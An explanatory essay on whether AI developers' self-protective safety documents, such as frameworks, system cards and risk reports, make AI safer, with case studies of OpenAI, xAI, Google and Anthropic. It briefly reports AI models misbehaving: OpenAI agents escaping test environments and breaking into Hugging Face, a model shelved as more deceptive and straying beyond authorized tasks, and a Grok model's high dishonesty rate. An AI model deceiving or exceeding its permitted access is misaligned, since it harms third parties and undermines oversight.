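# Does safety documentation written for self-protection still make AI safer?

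## What is a self-protective safety document, and how could it help?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish documents about the harm those models could do and the steps they take to prevent it. They began doing this voluntarily, but since January 2026 California law has required some of these documents. A developer also has self-interested reasons to write them, because a published safety policy can help it in court, with regulators, with customers, and in the press after an accident. Safety documents are self-protective when a developer writes them at least partly for these reasons.

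AI policy researchers disagree about whether self-protective safety documents make AI safer. Defenders argue that outsiders can check a written promise and criticize a published test result, whatever the author's motives. Skeptics answer that the developer chooses what to publish and can rewrite a promise that has become hard to keep, and that many of the intended readers depend on the developer.

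### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy that names the dangers it tests for and commits it to a response if a model proves dangerous enough. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for extra safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a High and a Critical level. A model at High in biology could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at Critical could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new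 threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. Some frameworks contain much less. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight, though all twelve had a procedure for updating the policy.

A developer publishes a system card for a single model, usually at release. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces the form to model cards, which researchers proposed in 2019 as short statements of a trained model's intended use, performance and limits. A system card also covers the filters and usage rules around the model, the tests for dangerous abilities, and the reasons for releasing it. (Google DeepMind calls its comparable documents model cards.) The card should explain how the developer applied the rules in its framework. In the card for its Claude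 4 models, Anthropic reported that it had released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard than Claude Sonnet 4, and described how it reached that decision. The same text has to serve all the readers Samadi lists: users, policymakers, safety researchers, journalists and business customers.

A risk report presents a developer's argument about the overall level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, requires these reports. The company must explain how its models' abilities, the specific ways they might cause harm, and its safeguards fit together, and whether it believes the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic publishes the reports with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them. According to Anthropic's changelog, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request such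 a review and approve the reviewers since April 2026.

Finally, a developer writes a compliance framework to satisfy a law. Anthropic published one shortly before California's new statute took effect, and kept the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while Anthropic's compliance documents use the statutory definitions. Readers therefore need to check which document they are reading to distinguish what Anthropic is legally required to do from what it intends to do.

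### What the law asks for

The California statute is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The full act, reproduced in the AGORA archive of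 AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows only the state's attorney general to seek civil penalties for breaking these rules, up to $1 million per violation. Employees responsible for managing the gravest risks can themselves sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of this and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier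 AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that a new state office can write further reporting rules.

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and they can follow a voluntary code to demonstrate that they have. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks signatories to write a framework, log how and why they change it, and give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. They must also give the office a Model Report on each model by the time it goes on the market, though the office can allow a short delay. The public may see much less, since signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying rules (European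 Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

### Why a developer would want to write them

Legal protection is the most obvious motive. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than developers get if they prove compliance some other way. In California, the exception for good-faith statements gives a developer reason to keep a careful record of what it knew and why it judged a risk acceptable. The same record could help it deflect blame. The RAISE Act expressly leaves a developer free to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a catastrophe, and a file of warnings and test results makes that argument easier.

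A developer that writes its safety documentation early can also influence regulation, and it has little to change if its own practices become law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes voluntary safety frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed.

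Money is also a factor. Samadi counts business customers among those who look to system cards for assurance, and investors have a similar interest in evidence that no lawsuit or ban is about to reduce their returns.

A company's motive for writing a safety document doesn't settle what the document does. If a company publishes a framework purely on its lawyers' advice, California law still requires the company to comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Good intentions don't guarantee that a document helps, either. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he welcomes the end of some older requirements because he felt they had been distorting the company's safety efforts.

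Knowing the motive still helps outsiders decide what to check, because a developer writing to protect itself has a reason to leave out damaging results and weaken promises that become inconvenient.

### Commitment

The defenders make three causal arguments, each of which fails if any one of its steps fails. The most familiar is about commitment. A developer publishes a promise specific enough to break, somebody would notice a breach, the breach would harm the developer, and the prospect of that harm changes what the developer does.

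Safety frameworks vary a good deal in how specific they are. xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize," a commitment that seems hard to breach. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is closer to a real test. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A doubling of the pace of AI progress would also count, if automation is the likely cause. But Anthropic itself determines whether either has happened, so an outsider would struggle to show that the company had failed to recognize a crossing.

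The consequences of a breach are also uncertain. Under SB 53, a single $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Multiple violations would cost more, but the main deterrents may have to be embarrassment, resignations and lost business.

Skeptics of this argument object that a developer can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. They call this goalpost-moving, which means changing a commitment, or its interpretation, once keeping it becomes burdensome. Anthropic's policy is the leading example. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has presented the most ambitious measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet some of them anyway, but says it cannot commit to following them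 unilaterally. For its nearer-term safety projects, it now publishes goals that it describes as "not hard commitments," and it promises to grade its own progress openly.

Karnofsky thinks people too easily got the impression that the old policy required Anthropic to pause on its own, and he holds Anthropic responsible. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, on balance, preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep.

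Anthropic has argued that SB 53 at least stops developers from abandoning such commitments "quietly." That seems right, because the statute makes a developer announce and justify a retreat, though it doesn't forbid one. The document Anthropic designates for SB 53 is its compliance framework, so it is less clear how much the law protects promises in the voluntary RSP.

### Scrutiny

Published facts could do some good even if no developer promised anything. If someone competent reads them, the resulting criticism could lead the developer to change course.

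Selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes true but favorable information and leaves out the rest, breaks this sequence at the start. Samadi describes a subtler version, in which a developer presents what sounds like a conclusion about safety but supports it with a narrow benchmark or a test whose method it only partly describes. Samwald and colleagues wrote a partial remedy into the EU code. For each relevant evaluation, signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The office therefore sees some material that the developer did not pick, but the code gives journalists and outside researchers no such right.

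Even full disclosure would need a reader who is able and willing to object. Skeptics point to the problem of captured audiences, readers whose access, income, time or frame of judgment depends on the author they are meant to judge. For example, an evaluator may need early access to the next model, or a customer may have already built a business on the current one. The EU code sets a demanding standard for outside evaluators, who may have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free of its control in reaching their conclusions.

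Unlike other readers, regulators can question a developer and then impose a penalty. The European Commission reports that its AI Office has been receiving information from developers since 2025 and has held technical discussions with them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. If a document led a developer to change its conduct in one of those discussions, outsiders might never hear of it. The scrutiny argument is therefore hard to confirm or dismiss from public evidence.

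### Norms

A safety document might also change how other companies behave. After one developer publishes, customers, reporters and regulators may compare its rivals with it, leading the rivals to publish documents of their own. If all goes well, the rivals' safety practices improve along with their documents.

Safety documentation has become more common. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, though most risk management is still voluntary. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU code's safety chapter may indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide.

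The last step is the doubtful one. METR compares what companies have written, and a company can copy a heading from a rival's document without running the rival's tests. Selective disclosure also makes the comparison less reliable, because each developer may be publishing a different favorable part of its results. And when one company moves its goalposts, others can follow. GovAI's verdict on Anthropic's revision depended partly on how other companies would react.

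### Safer than what?

"These documents improve safety" could mean that the world is safer with them than with no documents. It could also mean that they do as much good as documents written to guide decisions, which is a much stronger claim.

If a developer drops an awkward test result from a system card, the card may well still be better than no card, because researchers learn which other tests the developer ran and can ask about the gap. It could also do harm by reassuring readers who would otherwise have stayed wary. But it is a poor substitute for a document written to inform decisions. The executives deciding on a release need the awkward result on the first page, along with some idea of how wrong the tests might be and what would change the verdict. The EU code pushes developers in this direction by requiring signatories to justify their judgment that a model's risks are acceptable,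 list conditions that would undermine that justification, and update the report if one of them occurs.

The right comparison for a self-protective safety document depends on who is evaluating it. A legislator deciding whether to require publication is mostly comparing it with having no document. A developer's safety staff have limited time, so their alternative is the assessment they would have written if no court or reporter would ever read it. The same document can be better for the public than nothing, but worse for the people deciding on a release than the candid assessment it displaced.

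## Do developers do what their published documents say?

A purely self-interested developer will keep a demanding promise if it expects to lose more by breaking it. Let C be what the developer gives up by keeping the promise, p the chance that somebody notices a breach, and L what the developer loses if they do. The developer keeps its promise when C is less than p × L.

In a hypothetical case, a company has promised to finish a set of biology tests before it releases a model. The tests would delay the release by three weeks and cost $60 million in sales. The company sees a 20 percent chance that outsiders would find out it skipped them, and expects that discovery would cost it $200 million in lost contracts and resignations. The expected loss from skipping the tests is $40 million, less than the lost sales, so the company skips them. If an auditor's visits raised the chance of discovery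 to 50 percent, the expected loss would be $100 million and the company would run the tests. A $1 million fine, the most California can seek for a single violation, would add only $200,000 to the expected loss at a 20 percent chance of discovery.

Wording matters too, because people can see exactly what a company did and still disagree about whether it broke a promise. If the company had promised to run the tests "where appropriate," it could argue that they weren't appropriate in this case. If that argument worked half the time, the expected loss would drop to $20 million, even though the company had hidden nothing more than before.

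A high rate of kept promises would be weak evidence that promises change what developers do, because developers would run many of the safety tests anyway, either because customers want them or because engineers need the results. Cases in which keeping a promise hurt the developer would be stronger evidence.

AI developers also often decide for themselves whether the conditions that trigger a promise have been met. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold could have forced a slowdown. Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Karnofsky recalling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But a developer under that kind of pressure could avoid a slowdown without technically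 breaking any promise, by interpreting ambiguous test results as evidence that its model is below the threshold.

Publicity, like money, can hold a company to its word. The political theorist Jon Elster compared the assembly that wrote the American constitution in secret in 1787 with the French one that debated in public from 1789. In *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), he argued that an audience pushes self-interested speakers to talk about the common good, an effect he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy." Even a speaker who doesn't mean what he says looks like a fraud if he defends a rule on principle and then drops the principle when it starts to hurt him. He also has to concede something from the start, because a principle that always favors him convinces nobody. But Elster thought publicity had a drawback too, since people who have taken a position in front of a crowd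 are slower to change their minds.

The same thing could happen inside an AI company. An engineer who wants to delay a launch can quote the company's published principles to its executives, who may find it embarrassing to answer that the principles were for show. But a developer can usually avoid looking hypocritical by finding a public-spirited reason for doing the convenient thing, unless its principles are precise enough to rule that reason out. It can argue, for example, that a test wasn't designed for this kind of model, or that an early release will help people defend themselves.

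### Are the promises specific enough to check?

Researchers at SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk, graded the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The criteria come from a scheme that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Two people did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

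Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median score was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most developers could improve their frameworks a good deal just by adopting one another's provisions.

The scores are very low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard that other industries took decades to reach. They also graded only what companies had written, so the scores don't show whether a company follows its framework or takes precautions it hasn't written down. SaferAI had helped write one of the twelve frameworks, by the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February 2026 revision.

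The findings about wording are more useful here than the totals. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, typically using words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions that an outsider could check. Most hedged their commitments to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate." Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but the people making the decision usually kept broad discretion. OpenAI's leadership, for example, makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks." No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the vagueness makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. They suggest that the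 frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

Other researchers have looked for evidence that companies kept an older set of promises. Starting in 2023, the White House persuaded AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, on matters such as letting outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, reporting publicly on the models' limitations, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team discussed the scores they disagreed on.

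OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The average was 52 percent in the paper's abstract and 53.3 in its results section. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen got zero. The average for that commitment is 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 in the results section. The higher figure can't be right, because the commitment has three indicators and none of the five companies that scored anything met all three, which limits the average to at most 20.8 percent.

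A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, not leaks or press reports, and gave no point if they found no adequate evidence. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing anything about them. Silence is easiest to defend for security, since a detailed account of a company's defenses could help a thief.

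The method could also be too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they didn't make models that produced any. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Eight companies appear in both studies. They come out in roughly the same order but at very different heights.

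| Company | Safety framework, score out of 100 | White House commitments, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 80 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 83 |
| Meta | 21 | 67 |
| Google (Google DeepMind for the framework) | 20 | 77 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 73 |
| Amazon | 18 | 67 |
| Nvidia | 16 | 50 |
| Cohere | 8 | 43 |

Much of the gap comes from the grading, because showing some public evidence of action is easier than matching the paperwork of a nuclear plant. Neither column shows whether a promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it. Without such reports, the best evidence comes from individual cases in which keeping a promise meant giving something up.

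### Did OpenAI's framework make it pause?

The defenders' strongest case is OpenAI's treatment of its unreleased model Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. It now paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

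Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

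On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on August 28. It now judged its safeguards good enough to release the model, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

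The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework told the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued some Astra training and testing under the new controls, while a significant number of other jobs waited. It's hard to call that a breach, because the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified the standard, and OpenAI was working on that. Karnofsky described pressure to find that a model falls short of a threshold, but in this case OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold.

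There is a rival explanation for the training pause. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the pause to the escape of an unreleased model. OpenAI says Astra itself wasn't involved in the break-in.

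For the two-week pause, at least, the dates support the rival explanation. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on August 18. If it was over by then, it must have begun by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6. In September, OpenAI also said that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and that it had used the time to harden its training systems. So the most dramatic step, stopping frontier training, looks mainly like a response to an accident.

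The framework more plausibly explains the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI had defined Critical cyber abilities in advance, applied the definition to a particular model, tightened its controls within a day, and told the public. But the accident could also explain the restrictions. OpenAI's agents had just broken into somebody else's computers, so it had good reason to be careful with a model that was better at hacking, whatever its policy was. Officials and reporters were already watching, so p and L were both unusually high.

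OpenAI's own account shows how much the framework had left uncovered. OpenAI acknowledges that before July it had not monitored every training run and experiment in which a model could use tools, and it described its new approach as extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework." Crediting the framework with the whole slowdown would overstate the evidence, but the framework probably did affect how strictly OpenAI treated Astra and how soon outsiders heard about it.

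OpenAI made a more obvious sacrifice later that September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, reported that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. A rival version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

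Canceling a launch is expensive and hard to explain as public relations alone. But the decision is better evidence about OpenAI's internal standards than about its published thresholds. The framework's capability levels concern what a model can do, while Jain objected to how this one behaved. In August, after the break-in, OpenAI had announced that it would demand stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. Defenders can fairly reply that this announcement was a published commitment, and that OpenAI acted on it within six weeks.

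### Two promises that didn't hold so well

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a promise that anyone could check. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) set a limit for releasing a model: a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK. The tester first puts a question to the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then finds out what it believes by asking separately without that pressure, and compares the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it. A limit of 50 percent is lenient, but it is a number.

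The framework is dated August 20, 2025. Six days later, in the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI reported that its new coding model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. It released the model anyway, explaining that the model was meant for coding and that it didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns." xAI also acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave that as its reason for running most of its usual tests. It compared the dishonesty rate with that of an earlier model, Grok 4, but didn't mention the 50 percent limit.

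A critic on LessWrong pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit had no exception for particular uses. The sentence containing the limit has none, but elsewhere in the framework xAI wrote that the benefits of some types of release might conceivably outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. xAI could have relied on that passage, but it would have had to argue that this model's benefits were large enough. Instead, it argued that the bad result didn't matter much. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous as a coding agent than in conversation, because an agent can act on its own.

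xAI's next results were within the limit. Gallagher writes that Grok 4.1 Thinking had an "honesty rate" of 49 percent, but this is a slip. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI gives 49 percent as the *dishonesty* rate, one point below the limit, and 46 percent for the version that answers without reasoning first. Both were worse than Grok 4, at 43 percent. In the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI reports a much better 27 percent. It used a modified version of MASK that time, so the improvement may be partly due to the change in the test. (The card gives Grok 4 the same 43 percent as before, without making clear whether xAI tested it again.)

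xAI's framework requires its models to answer less than 5 percent of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In the Grok 4.1 model card, xAI reported that its filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions, which seems to be within the limit. When the questions came with text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20 percent. The framework doesn't specify which of these conditions the limit applies to, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether xAI met it.

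Somebody was almost certain to notice that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded xAI's limit, because xAI had published both the limit and the result. But xAI doesn't seem to have faced a loss large enough to make delaying the model worthwhile. Elster's mechanism worked only partly, because xAI felt the need to explain itself but could easily find a public-spirited explanation.

Google's case is harder to judge. Its safety framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about difficult problems. Gallagher reports that the updated version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. That increase seems large enough to require new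 evaluations under the framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published safety evaluations for the new Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that for seven days people were using an unannounced model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

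The timing makes that plausible, but it's still an inference about which model was running on Google's servers. The promise Gallagher quotes is to evaluate, and Google says it did. If it did, it may have kept its word in a way no one else can confirm. Google's two answers don't fit together well, since it's unclear why it would have needed additional evaluations if the old ones applied. Still, the evidence of a breach is much weaker than in xAI's case, where the limit and the failing score both come from the company itself.

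Other lapses have involved late publication. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. There has also been a dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex that the company didn't apply. The answer depends on how one reads a sentence in the framework.

### An insider's view

Outsiders can compare a published limit with a published score, but they can't see how executives decided to respond. People who worked on the documents are better placed to judge whether the company follows them. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes when it launches a model, had resigned by early October 2026. Digital Market Reports quotes him calling the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs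 to.

Robinson's criticism deserves weight because of the job he held. But it is one person's judgment, and a company with a broken culture can still publish accurate safety reports. A team can describe its tests truthfully even if executives give it too little time to run them or set a launch date before reading the results. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the complaint either. The company slowed down for Astra and shelved GPT-6.1, but a company that stops for an emergency can still cut corners in its routine work.

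## What happens when a published commitment becomes inconvenient?

A developer that finds a promise too burdensome can break it, as xAI did, or rewrite it before having to keep it. Anthropic rewrote its promise in February 2026 by replacing version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. It announced the change and explained it at length before reaching a point where the old version might have stopped it. People still disagree about whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or backing out of a promise.

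### What Anthropic promised, before and after

In version 2.2, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered packages called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its ordinary models needed ASL-2. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction needed ASL-3, which included stronger barriers to misuse and enough security to keep criminals from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic wrote that if it discovered during training that a new model was as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard." In the worst case, it would delete the weights. Anthropic left the next level, ASL-4, mostly undefined, but expected that level to include protection against theft by governments.

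Anthropic had also committed to treating a model as though it had crossed the ASL-3 thresholds if it couldn't show that the model was safely below them. But in a footnote, it said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. It would then acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

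In version 3.0, Anthropic moved its promises to delay into an appendix about competitors. It promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own, meaning roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. That delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it needs time to match competitors' precautions, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about risk.

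Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop unless a reckless rival gave it a reason to continue. After these changes, it continues unless it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that all its close rivals are being careful, and it warns that it often won't have enough information to tell.

Anthropic did add one requirement for cases where it judges that the danger from the whole industry is high but that its own models add little to it. If that reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

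### The reasons Anthropic gave

In comments to TIME quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." He didn't think it made sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic makes the same argument in the policy itself, saying that if careful developers paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen."

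But METR had already anticipated the problem of competition when it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, in work that Karnofsky contributed to. It suggested an escape clause for this problem, and Anthropic's footnote was such a clause. So Kaplan's reason doesn't explain why Anthropic needed a new policy when it could have waited and used the footnote.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thought that keeping the old requirements alongside a more realistic plan would leave staff unsure which to follow. He also doubted that using the escape clause would alarm anyone. Other developers might instead conclude that "RSP commitments can be scrapped as soon as they're sufficiently inconvenient." He preferred to revise the policy on principle before that point.

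Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross thresholds calling for ASL-4 or higher within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect a model from government hackers in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. In its announcement, Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had described the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible."

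### How a strict promise can distort a test

Tests were supposed to trigger the pause, but Karnofsky writes that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds "could be extremely damaging to the company," with "little discernible public benefit." He felt pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and "to declare our risk mitigations to be on track to be strong enough."

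A stricter promise can lead a company to demand stronger evidence before it admits to a danger, even if no one lies. Suppose a company is deciding whether to declare a model dangerous, and failing to declare a truly dangerous model would cost it $1 billion in later harm. If declaring means adding filters for $50 million, the company should declare once it thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If declaring means a pause that costs $800 million, the company will wait until it is more than 80 percent sure.

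In May 2025, Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, Karnofsky writes, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had acted on ambiguous evidence when the precaution was manageable. But it had accepted the burden of proof, so similar ambiguity at the next level could have forced it into a very long pause.

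But the argument depends on the company grading its own tests. An outside evaluator who lost nothing from a pause would have no such reason to wait for stronger evidence. Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let someone else decide when it applied. It took only a small step in that direction. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has withheld important parts from the public. Karnofsky explains that hardly anyone has experience with such reviews and that suitable reviewers without ties to Anthropic are hard to find. Anthropic is trying to start regular reviews sooner.

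### OpenAI's escape clause

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) contains a clause much like Anthropic's old footnote. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post announcing the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards." OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that lowering its requirements "does not meaningfully increase" the overall danger, and it would keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective," presumably than the rival's.

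Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split on the revision, with several praising OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model posing more than a "medium risk," but the new clause could apply even to a model at the Critical level.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy. It applies only after a rival has released something, which outsiders can usually see, and OpenAI has to announce that it is using the clause. Until then, all of OpenAI's requirements stand.

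However, the conditions are weaker than they look. OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Once a dangerous model is available to everyone, the company can more easily argue that a second one adds little to the overall risk. And if the rival has almost no safeguards, nearly any safeguards would be "more protective," so the least careful developer could set the standard for the others.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows that a leading company can stop some of its work for weeks without waiting for its competitors to do the same. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's slowdown six months later only partly contradicts him, since the Hugging Face break-in probably explains much of it.

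### How much of a revision do developers disclose?

Anthropic's retreat in 2026 made headlines, but an earlier one drew much less notice. In its first policy, in 2023, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In the October 2024 version, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels," and allowed faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. It kept a narrower promise to pause training. In its changelog, Anthropic wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it didn't mention that it had dropped the general promise to pause.

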